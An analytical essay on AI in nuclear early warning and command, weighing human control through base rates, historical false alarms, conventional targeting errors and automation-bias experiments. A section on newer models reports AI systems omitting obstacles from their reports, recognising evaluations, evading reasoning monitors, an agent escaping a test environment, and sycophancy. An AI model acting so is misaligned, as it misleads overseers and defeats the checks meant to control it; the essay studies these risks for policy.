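For the original detector, the ratio in brackets is 999, which shortens starting odds of a million to one against to about a thousand to one against. A human check multiplies the odds again by its own ratio. If the person sees only the detector's output and approves whatever it flags, that ratio is one and the odds stay the same.

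| What supports the alarm | Chance that it means an attack |
|---|---|
| The original detector alone | 0.1% |
| The detector and a person who sees only its output | 0.1% |
| The detector and a person with independent evidence, who confirms 99% of real attacks and 1% of false alarms | 9% |
| The same person, if one false alarm in ten comes from a fault that also corrupts the independent evidence | 0.9% |
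| Two independent detectors of the original quality | 50% |

The fourth row is the important one for AI. With fully independent evidence, the person lets through one false alarm in a hundred. If a shared fault corrupts that evidence a tenth of the time, about eleven in a hundred get through. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Several safeguards fail for the same reason, so their failure rates can't simply be multiplied. If the satellite picture, the radar picture and the intelligence summary have all passed through one model, an error in that model could corrupt all three, so they may amount to only one piece of evidence.

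A person can have independent information that does not come from a sensor. They may know that there is no crisis, that an exercise is due that morning, or, like the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov in 1983, that a real first strike would involve far more missiles than the screen shows. Lin makes a similar point about November 1979, when a training tape ended up running in an operational American warning computer. Recognising the mistake required someone who could look outside the sensor data. Lin thinks an AI that combined every sensor would almost certainly have mistaken the tape for a real attack, because a realistic tape contains all the sensor data that an attack would produce.

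A high confidence score does not solve the problem. In the journal Survival, the political scientist Nathan Orlando describes a 1960 radar warning from Greenland of a Soviet missile attack, with a stated probability of 99.9%. The radar had detected the Moon rising over Norway, according to the passage quoted in RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*. Such a figure may reflect only how well a signal matches the expected pattern of a missile, without accounting for how rarely anyone fires one. The confidence scores that the Pentagon wants from its planned tool for tracking space and missile threats could mislead officers in the same way.

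The one-in-a-million base rate is an illustration, and the results depend heavily on it. If the rate rose to one in a thousand during a severe crisis, about half of the original detector's alarms would be real, and leaders would have good reason to take them more seriously. But a crisis also brings jamming, troop movements and unusual launches, so the detector would probably produce more false alarms than it did in testing.

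### Whether people can check in time

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, doubt that AI's faster processing will give leaders the extra time its supporters expect. A crew cannot tell from a detector's average accuracy whether a particular alarm is one of its rare mistakes. Since a mistake could start a nuclear war, people have to check every alarm, which takes time. If the software saves three minutes and the extra check takes four, the president has one minute less to decide.

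This objection is sound but incomplete. Crews must already verify warnings from older equipment, so the objection applies only to the extra checking that AI requires. Radar confirmation also arrives at the same time regardless of how the satellite data were processed. AI would probably slow crews down if they had to work out why the model had raised the alarm, but it could save time if they only had to compare its result with data from an independent sensor.

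Commanders can also create time pressure themselves, even when no missile is incoming. Amoroso and colleagues cite reports in +972 Magazine about AI systems that the Israeli military allegedly used to choose bombing targets in Gaza. Anonymous sources told the magazine that output had risen from 50 targets a year to 100 a day and that superiors judged staff by the number they produced. One source reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike. A warning centre that bought software to clear more tracks per hour could put its crews under similar pressure, even in peacetime.

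Checking an AI system's warning is even harder when its reasoning is opaque. Klare and Liang's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (Arms Control Association, 2024) describes how a warning model could be trained badly. Real data on nuclear attacks do not exist, so developers might train the model on thousands of simulated surprise attacks. It could overfit, learning patterns peculiar to the simulations, and later mistake a conventional strike or a single demonstration explosion for the start of a nuclear assault. An adversary could also secretly tamper with the training data. No officer could find either fault in a crisis by looking at the model's parameters.

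Yet people can safely use equipment they do not understand. Few presidents, for example, could explain how an infrared satellite works. An opaque model is most dangerous when people have no other way to check its output. Opacity therefore matters much less in a model that feeds one of two separate sensor chains, because the other chain provides a check, than in a model that merges them.

Even people who can check a machine's advice may not do so. Amoroso and colleagues point out that an officer who wrongly overrides a machine will take the blame personally, while one who wrongly follows it can blame the machine. They also draw on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's finding that people tend to judge by the information in front of them and neglect what is missing, especially when short of time. Researchers have measured automation bias in aviation and other fields where people must decide quickly.

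Saltini and Pan also worry about the opposite error, excessive distrust, but its effect on the risk of a mistaken launch depends on whether the system reports an attack. An officer who distrusts an alarm and waits makes a mistaken launch less likely, although the delay could weaken retaliation if the attack is real. But distrust could also lead a frightened crew to overrule a filter that had correctly rejected a track as noise, which would make a mistaken launch more likely.

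### Faults in newer models

In 2024 Saltini and Pan listed four faults of advanced AI: it confidently produces false information, people cannot fully explain its outputs, attackers can compromise it, and it may not follow human goals and values. Models have become far more capable since then, and "unreliable" alone no longer describes them well. But greater reliability creates another problem, because people who have seen a system get a thousand answers right have little reason to check the next one.

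In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its new GPT-6.2 models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra had. The finding comes from two tests, and added instructions in the company's coding agent substantially reduced the omissions. In a warning centre, a model might similarly fail to mention that a radar feed had dropped out. An officer who read its fluent assessment of a missile track, without learning that half the data were missing, would see no reason to question it.

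OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was under evaluation and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a good result in certification is weaker evidence of how it will behave in service. An officer also cannot assume that the model's written reasoning accurately shows how it reached its answer. OpenAI places both new models at its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity capabilities, so the threat of hacking has grown since 2024, although defenders can use such models too.

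In 1979 the American warning computer reported an exercise as a real attack. A model that detects signs of a test might make the reverse mistake and classify a real attack as an exercise. Both errors are a risk for a military that rehearses nuclear war on the same networks it would use to fight one.

An OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and reached outside infrastructure. Gryazin argues in *Beyond the Rome Declaration* that this shows that assurances about a model's behaviour are insufficient, and that governments need several layers of barriers to keep AI tools away from data and functions they are not authorised to use. Gryazin accepts that the incident does not show that a language model could penetrate nuclear command.

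The 2024 list did not include sycophancy. Liu reports in the South China Morning Post that PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, called it a "severe threat" because models may alter facts to suit the user's existing opinions. This would be most harmful when a leader already suspected an attack. The model would repeat the leader's suspicion as an assessment, which would look like a second opinion.

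These findings all concern general-purpose language models and agents. A small classifier that sorts radar tracks cannot flatter an officer or detect that it is being tested. So for now, the findings apply mainly to intelligence summaries, tools that propose options, and data-fusion software built on language models. Most of these would enter nuclear decisions from outside NC3.

### Why human control may still be worth promising

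These arguments do not justify removing the person. Klare and Liang regard the human in the loop as a starting point, and would also separate early-warning systems from the systems that authorise nuclear use, so that a person has to carry information from one to the other. Even a person with no independent evidence would then prevent a software fault from leading directly to a launch order, and would give others a chance to notice the fault.

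A person can also refuse to launch even when the warning is correct. Lin argues that wisdom, compassion and mercy have a place in nuclear decisions, and that people who feel no horror at nuclear war should probably not be making them. The base-rate calculation leaves this out because it covers only whether an attack is real, not whether to retaliate.

Saltini and Pan propose a numerical limit on the risk of accidental launch, and they count operators who double-check the source data as one of the safeguards. But they object to treating a promise to keep a human in the loop as sufficient.

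Their claim that such promises create false confidence has the least evidence. They name no government that became less careful after making one. Scharre and Depp support the American-Chinese statement as a "valuable first step", but they are not complacent, since they say that much work remains. However, a source familiar with US military policy complained of "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or friendly fire, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. The source meant conventional targeting, but the complaint also applies to the nuclear pledges, which do not set out a procedure either.

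**A stricter definition.** Meaningful human control could repair the promise if governments agreed on what it requires. Amoroso and colleagues start from a standard that the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed for autonomous weapons in 2021 and extend it to decision-support systems. Under their version, decision-makers must be able to:

- judge whether the system has perceived the situation correctly
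- form considered, well-informed opinions of its recommendations
- foresee the likely effects of acting on them
- filter its information and advice

One proposal for strengthening human oversight has three parts. Designers should build systems that slow people down at high-stakes decisions and warn them when they are probably relying too much on the system. Governments should spell out who is responsible for what, from design to use. Training should teach operators to question the system's outputs and to notice when they are accepting its advice only because it matches what they already believed.

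Launch under attack would almost certainly fail this test. The president has at most about seven minutes to decide, and an interface that slowed the decision would use up some of them. A government that took the definition seriously would have to keep AI out of the warning chain or stop relying on launch under attack. Lin notes that a country without vulnerable silo-based missiles would not need to launch on warning, which would reduce the danger from a false alarm, whatever its cause.

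Isabelle Williams similarly says in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that it is unclear what meaningful control would be if leaders depend on AI-generated assessments, or if AI has left them so little time to decide that they need it to keep up. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for security agreements that turn the political principle of human control into operational safeguards.

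Saltini and Pan could object that a definition, however strict, does not produce a probability. Governments could at least make the definition measurable. For example, they could insert false alarms into exercises without telling the crews, then count how many the crews reject in the time a real attack would allow. The test would not reproduce the fear of a real attack, but its result would be better than no figure.

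AI could also lower the risk by giving people fewer false alarms to judge. Agahi warns that analysts may struggle to process the growing volume of satellite and radar data quickly enough in a crisis, and suggests that software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) suggests that AI in early warning could give leaders more time to decide and to de-escalate.

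Reducing false alarms helps more than the base-rate example first suggests. A tenfold cut raises the chance that any one alarm is real from only 0.1% to 1%, but it also removes nine-tenths of the occasions for a fatal mistake. If crews stayed equally careful, the risk of a mistaken launch due to a false alarm would fall tenfold.

Crews might become less careful as false alarms become rarer. Suppose a warning centre's false alarms fall from 100 a year to 10, while the chance that the crew believes any one of them rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The crew would still believe a false alarm about once in ten years. Some increase in trust would even be rational, because each alarm would be ten times more likely to be real.

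Developers would also struggle to prove the improvement in advance. Messmer points out that crisis data differ from peacetime data, so a filter that works well in peacetime may work worse in a crisis. Agahi adds that recognising a launch is easier than deciding whether it is a threat, because that judgement depends on a political and military context that the software may lack.

The benefit is most secure where AI adds a check without replacing an existing one. Lin suggests using it to flag warning signs, for other people to review, in the records of those with access to nuclear weapons. This would help against unauthorised use. Agahi's proposed fault detector would similarly help against false warnings, as long as crews could still see the original satellite and radar data. If the detector missed a broken sensor, the crew would be no worse off than they are today. If it wrongly flagged a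 working one, they could compare its readings with the other sensor's before deciding which to believe.

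## What false alarms and military accidents show

In the best-known nuclear false alarms, people doubted a computer's warning and held back. In several cases involving conventional weapons, people also had a chance to doubt, but forces still hit an airliner, two friendly aircraft and a school. Supporters and critics of human control can both draw on this history. The most important differences between the cases are what other evidence people could check and how many steps separated their mistake from the firing of a weapon.

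### The training data of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a mass Soviet missile strike. Test software that simulated an attack had got into the live display. The false attack also appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which at the time ran the American bombers and land-based missiles. Newspapers blamed a staff member for loading the wrong tape, but according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), how the software reached the display remained unexplained, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

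Twelve days later, Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, sent President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, an explanation that Defence Secretary Harold Brown had written for the president. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles in flight, but the radars had detected no missiles and the infrared satellites no launches, though both were working normally. Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed discrepancies within 60 seconds because they received some sensor data directly rather than through NORAD's computer. Brown wrote that officers judged the attack false in under six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes for NORAD's own assessment.

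These details complicate Lin's view that an AI combining every sensor would have believed the simulation. The simulated data entered NORAD's computer, not the sensors. Software connected directly to the satellites and radars would have detected nothing, and a simple program could have flagged the mismatch with NORAD's computer. Lin's worry does apply to an AI that ran on that computer and replaced the direct feeds, because replacing them would have removed the comparison that exposed the error.

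Ten fighters still took off in response to the false picture, and so did the plane from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the president aboard. Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces also went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. Brown was closer to the evidence, but he had a reason to reassure the president. Carter wrote on the memorandum that the incident "should have been reported to me immediately", according to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*. Brzezinski's deputy, David Aaron, complained that he could not work out from Brown's account what had happened.

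Brown also assured Carter that new rules for connecting the test computer had made a repeat impossible. Within four months, test data went out as real twice more. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), a radar computer treated a simulated target as real on 5 March 1980, and the next day an operator in Australia set a switch incorrectly. Staff recognised both errors at once, but knowing that a test was under way made this much easier. A general was monitoring each test, and everyone on the network had received 72 hours' notice of the second.

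NORAD asked for a separate test computer before the 1979 alarm but did not get the money. After the alarm, it built a separate test site for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor.

### The faulty chip of June 1980

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) reconstructed one false alert for the Senate. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Staff phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty controller still sent the bomber crews to start their engines, because instructions then called for this on any indication of attack. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

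The command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not build up as they would in a real attack, and different headquarters were seeing different attacks.

Only the sensor check was there by design. The other two clues appeared because the fault was random, and neither would have appeared if it had sent every headquarters the same plausible false warning. Errors by generative AI models may be harder to spot than a scrambled message, because developers train these models to produce plausible output.

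Engineers traced the alarm to a 46-cent chip. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending messages in the format of a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD had no screen that showed what it was sending, so its staff could not see that they were reporting an attack. On 6 June they ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The false alarm recurred, and bomber crews started their engines again.

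Some responses to the alarm went ahead even after it was known to be false. On 3 June, Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat. Its crew was following the routine for that level of alarm and stayed in the air for several hours.

Hart and Goldwater insisted that the United States had not come close to starting a nuclear war. GAO wrote in 1981 that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis", and told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because a launch would have needed several more decisions by senior leaders, while a crisis might have needed only Soviet officers to notice American bombers starting their engines. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had already protested to Carter about the 1979 alarm.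 When journalists asked whether an American alert could set off a Soviet one, a Pentagon official could only express hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

Even the most famous story from these alarms has an uncertain date. Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, recounted that William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report roughly 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from phoning the president when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive placed the call in November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits better because that alarm began at 2:26 in the morning, and a chip turning zeros into 2s could produce the number 2,200.

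Odom had received an even more urgent call on 3 October 1979. A radar in Oregon had detected a rocket body falling out of orbit and reported it as a missile from a submarine just off the coast. Odom told Brzezinski that the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). By some accounts, the officers who rejected the November alarm took longer than that, and they had several sensors to compare.

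### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes four alarms, each probably lasting less than ten minutes. Satellites caused one of the alarms and helped resolve the other three by showing no sign of a massive attack.

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite system Oko reported five American missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning. Ground radars could not yet confirm or rule out an attack, because any missiles would still have been below their horizon. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to rely on his belief that a real first strike would be much larger and on his distrust of the new system. He reported a false alarm, although he later said he had never been certain.

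Nobody can know whether Petrov prevented a mistaken nuclear strike, as Arab News says he did, because his superiors and the Soviet leadership would still have had to believe the report and order a launch. But Petrov told the BBC, "They were lucky it was me on shift that night," and he thought that nobody above him would have questioned the report.

Petrov's case suggests that human control alone is not a reliable safeguard. The Soviet Union would have had a human in the loop whoever was on duty, but Petrov thought the outcome depended on who it was. His reasoning that a real attack would involve many missiles would also have failed if the United States had opened with a few to blind Soviet defences.

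On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. On Russian radar it resembled a missile from an American submarine. Russian officers reportedly feared it was the opening of an attack, perhaps meant to blind their radars with a nuclear explosion at high altitude. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Officers tracked the rocket for several minutes until its path clearly led away from Russia, and satellites showed no wider attack.

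Some specialists doubt that Russia ever came near to launching, and the Russian government has not published a full account. The alarm arose because Norway had announced its launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The Americans had easily caught their test-data error of 6 March 1980 because a similar notice had arrived.

### When people got it wrong

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's inquiry, compared the crew's reports with the data recorded by the ship's Aegis combat system. The data correctly showed that the airliner had been climbing at a normal speed and transmitting a civilian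 code.

Fogarty thought an operator had probably linked the airliner to a military signal from another aircraft, which was on the ground at the airport the airliner had just left. Once someone had called the airliner an F-14, others interpreted later data to fit that label. He blamed stress and "unconscious distortion of data".

The captain's large screens did not show altitude, so crew members had to read it from small numerical displays and compare successive figures to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. The captain had less than four minutes between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Holding fire also looked dangerous, because a year earlier Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on another American ship, the USS Stark. The captain of a nearby frigate had judged that the aircraft was no threat, but nobody reconciled the two assessments in time.

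During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence crews made the opposite mistake and trusted a computer that was wrong. On 23 March an American battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. On 2 April another Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the Patriot computer, using classification rules that were too broad, had classified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile heading for the battery. The Tornado's identification signal was probably not working, and the battery lacked the communications equipment that would have given it a wider picture. The crew had about a minute to decide. They were fully trained, but their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than identifying false alarms.

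A task force of the Pentagon's Defense Science Board reached a similar conclusion about Patriot as a whole. The system ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained operators to trust its software. Patriot units dealt with nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the campaign, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Some 60 batteries were monitoring the sky, and the task force estimated that there were millions of chances to mistake a friend for an enemy. This is the base-rate problem in practice. With so many chances for a mistake, even a tiny error rate was enough to kill people. The task force wanted operators to have more control over the system's major actions.

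Judging by the two inquiries, more trust in the computer might have saved the airliner, while less might have saved the Tornado. Teaching crews to be sceptical of machines would have addressed only the Tornado case. Both crews that fired needed a quick way to check the computer's conclusion against other evidence.

### Lavender and Minab

Evidence about recent targeting software is weaker because no government has published a comparable inquiry. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call cited six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers in reporting that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said that a sample check had found the system was right about 90% of the time, and that human reviewers often confirmed only that the target was a man. If the same error rate held for the whole list, it included up to about 3,700 people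 by mistake, and a review that checked only whether the target was a man would have removed only the women among them.

The Israeli military denies using AI to identify militants and describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. The dispute is over what Lavender did and how carefully people reviewed its output. The magazine's figures for the rise in the number of targets Israel produces are better supported, because Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, has stated them publicly. But they concern a different system, Gospel, which proposes buildings and other sites to bomb.

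On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American air campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, but The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. UN investigators have since found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime.

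There is also strong evidence that the intelligence was outdated. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 the school had separate entrances and walls dividing it from the base, and an image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and play markings. One American analyst reportedly noticed the changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database.

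AI's part in the strike is much less certain. Arab News notes that the US government has not disclosed whether it used AI at Minab. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System to choose targets across the campaign. Unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told the Los Angeles Times that the school site went into Maven still labeled a Revolutionary Guard facility and came out as a recommended target for the first day.

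If they are right, software that includes AI handled the target. But Maven combines more than 150 data inputs with planning tools, and nothing published shows that an AI model misread an image or invented the school's classification as a base. People had misclassified the school years earlier and never corrected the error.

Sources disagree about how the staff then used the software. According to the same officials, some personnel at US Central Command, which conducted the strike, relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale intelligence. Palantir says that it is not responsible for finding faults in the intelligence and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. But The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's three sources, who said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain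 alerts to re-verify old intelligence and that officials ignored them for "expediency". Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also cites sources who blame people and outdated data.

Each account could be true of different staff or programs, but overtrust and haste call for different remedies. Better training might help an officer who assumes the software checks dates, but it would do little for one who sees the alert and has no time to act on it. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven had cut the time needed to work on target lists from hours to several minutes. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and it did not review the site.

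Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, has said that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". No published account suggests that this promise was broken at Minab. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. Software like this could have helped prevent the strike if someone had used it as an extra check and had time to act on the result.

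### How far the cases can carry the argument

The public record is weak evidence that people catch nuclear errors more reliably than conventional ones, because it would look much the same if they were equally good at both. Suppose people catch nine errors in ten in each setting. In conventional war, the nine they catch leave little trace, and the one they miss leads to deaths and an inquiry. With nuclear warnings, a single complete failure could mean nuclear war, so as long as no such war has happened, every false alarm on record will have ended well.

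The famous alarms are also a tiny fraction of those people handled. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings between January 1979 and June 1980, and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. Only four alarms led to a threat assessment conference with more senior officers, and none led to the missile attack conference that would have brought in the president. These figures are better evidence for human checking than a handful of dramatic stories, because they show that officers resolved nearly everything at the lowest level. But most of the readings probably had an obvious explanation, so the figures are weaker evidence about difficult cases.

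Official accounts differ even on how common false alarms were. Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, told Carter there had been seven since 1960, and that NORAD's commander had never expressed confidence that any of them was an attack. The following year Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that officials' complacency about them disturbed him.

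Secrecy also keeps the public record incomplete. A minor alarm on 28 May 1980 became public only in 2012, when the National Security Archive published documents, and Bruce Blair wrote that American warning failures continued after 1980 without triggering alerts. Much less is available on Soviet and Russian alarms, and almost nothing on those of the other nuclear powers. Elise Rowan, in a chapter for Minot's *Nuclear Scholars Initiative* (2015), notes that two former defence secretaries, Robert McNamara and William Perry, credited luck for the absence of nuclear war. The public cases cannot settle whether they were right, and estimating a probability from a list of incidents requires further assumptions.

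Brown was more confident, telling Carter in June 1980 that "human safeguards" left "no chance" of an irreversible action. A few alarms that ended well cannot support such a strong claim, especially since none of the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 came during a military confrontation with the Soviet Union. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that officers might have reacted more strongly if an alarm had coincided with high tension or a Soviet missile test.

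Such a coincidence was quite possible. On 15 March 1980, nine days after test data had gone out as real, the Soviet Union fired four submarine-launched missiles in a training exercise, and the warning system briefly projected that one might land in the United States. If the launch had happened during the June malfunction, officers would have lost their best reason for dismissing the display, which was that the sensors showed nothing. However, false warnings also occurred during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and people got through those without a nuclear war too.

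The conventional cases apply only partly to nuclear command. The captain of the Vincennes could fire on his own authority, and he thought waiting might kill his crew. An officer in a warning centre cannot launch anything, and several more people, who know how serious a mistake would be, would have to believe a false report before anyone acted on it. This should make nuclear decisions safer. But the crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries were in combat and expected to be attacked, as warning crews would in a war between nuclear powers. The conventional failures may therefore be a better guide to a wartime alarm than the peacetime false alarm of 1980.

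After the June alarms, Strategic Air Command began requiring its duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's warning with data straight from the sensors before sending crews to the bombers. The officer had already been in the loop, but the earlier instructions had not required that comparison.

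## What controlled experiments show about people and language models

Experiments can measure how often people accept bad advice from a machine, because researchers control when the machine is wrong. Accident inquiries cannot measure this, because they start from cases that killed people or became famous. Researchers have run controlled experiments on people who receive AI advice and, mostly in separate studies, on language models that play national leaders or recommend actions in a crisis.

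### Friend or enemy

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Britain. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some features hidden. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the researchers described it as either extensively tested or still in testing. They randomized whether the advice was correct.

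Participants switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. Reliance on the AI rose and then fell as people's knowledge of AI increased. In the authors' statistical model, people with the least background in AI switched 20% of the time after AI advice, those in the middle 25%, and those with the most 16%. The authors compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. Participants who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores.

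None of these figures measures automation bias directly. They include cases where someone replaced a wrong answer with a right one, which is a good use of the adviser, and rounds in which the adviser agreed with the participant, who then had no reason to change anything.

In a more relevant follow-up, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) gave the same task in May 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice by comparing the aircraft with a guide.

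Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the public in 9.0%. Those shares include rounds in which the AI was right, so this mistake was impossible. For rounds in which the AI was wrong, the authors used a model to estimate rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI.

The authors also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that people reject good advice from AI more often than they accept bad advice. That conclusion looks doubtful. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the 516 cadet rounds they analyse almost match the number of easier rounds with any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44%, or about 519). The 45% therefore probably includes many people who were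 right from the start and kept their answer.

The evidence that cadets and the public differed is stronger than the evidence for any explanation of why. Cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores may not completely remove that difference. The two surveys were also three years apart, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed theirs. West Point teaches its cadets about AI, but the study cannot show that this teaching made them more careful, because no cadets were randomly assigned to go without it.

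### Labels, explanations and training

Designers of warning software often propose showing users how confident the system is. The cadets responded to this kind of information. They switched 8.5% of the time when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and 4.6% when they described it as still in testing, while the comparison group's rates barely differed (11.7% and 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust.

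The cadets' reaction was sensible, but it could not help them spot bad advice, because the researchers had set the accuracy of the advice separately from the label. The "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one. A confidence score on a missile warning would influence a trained officer in the same way whether or not it was reliable, so the people who build the system would have to establish that it was reliable.

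Explanations of AI output have a mixed record. According to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, the most effective designs get users to question the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple, or that take a lot of effort to follow, can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. This evidence suggests that the Pentagon's planned threat-tracking tool would help officers most by showing them where its data came from, so that they know where to check.

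Better software can also make people worse at catching its mistakes. Lyell and Coiera found in a 2016 review that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Crews using a nuclear warning filter that worked well would be relying on a consistently accurate aid for years.

Training is the remedy governments mention most readily, but the evidence for it is indirect. The cadets' results are encouraging. But in the nine-country results, people with a moderate background in AI relied on it more than people with hardly any. If their background caused this, a short introductory course could make operators more trusting without making them better at noticing errors.

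### A president with fifteen minutes

Even without AI, a leader warned of an attack may decide badly. Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt built a virtual-reality simulation in which the participant plays the American president as missiles approach. The participant has 15 minutes to respond and chooses among retaliatory strikes that would kill between 5 and 45 million people, according to *15 Minutes to Save the World*, published by IFSH, the Hamburg peace research institute where Kütt works.

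Weiner and Kütt collected their data from students at Princeton and policy professionals in Washington between September and December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. *Testing the Assumptions of Decision Making in a Nuclear Crisis* (Weiner 2024) describes one experiment and two controlled observations. Nuclear deterrence assumes that leaders can weigh the costs and consequences of using nuclear weapons. Weiner concludes that the results cast doubt on how far any president would meet that expectation.

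The participants were students and policy staff, not presidents, and a headset cannot reproduce the fear of a real attack. These differences are not very reassuring, because a real president would probably be more frightened and would have less than half as long to decide. The study does not show how well people under such pressure can tell a false warning from a true one, the question that matters most for the risk of a mistaken launch.

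The options people are given also affect what they decide. The Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, a commentary on a film about a nuclear decision, summarises research in which many people choose "no launch" when it is an explicit option. When it is missing, most choose some form of retaliation, even if they are deeply uneasy about it. Software that drafts response options could therefore push a president towards a launch without recommending one, by leaving "no launch" off the list. Human staff can do the same, so a rule that every list must include waiting would be useful whether software or people write the list.

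### Why automated threats are tempting

Most arguments for automating nuclear weapons concern speed or surviving a first strike. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested another possible motive, that a threat may work better if no human can call it off. They surveyed British members of parliament and two samples of the British public.

In an experiment described in War on the Rocks, respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening a nuclear attack on Britain and other NATO countries if they came to Estonia's aid. The researchers varied how Russia made the threat. Respondents found it more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Russia had automated it.

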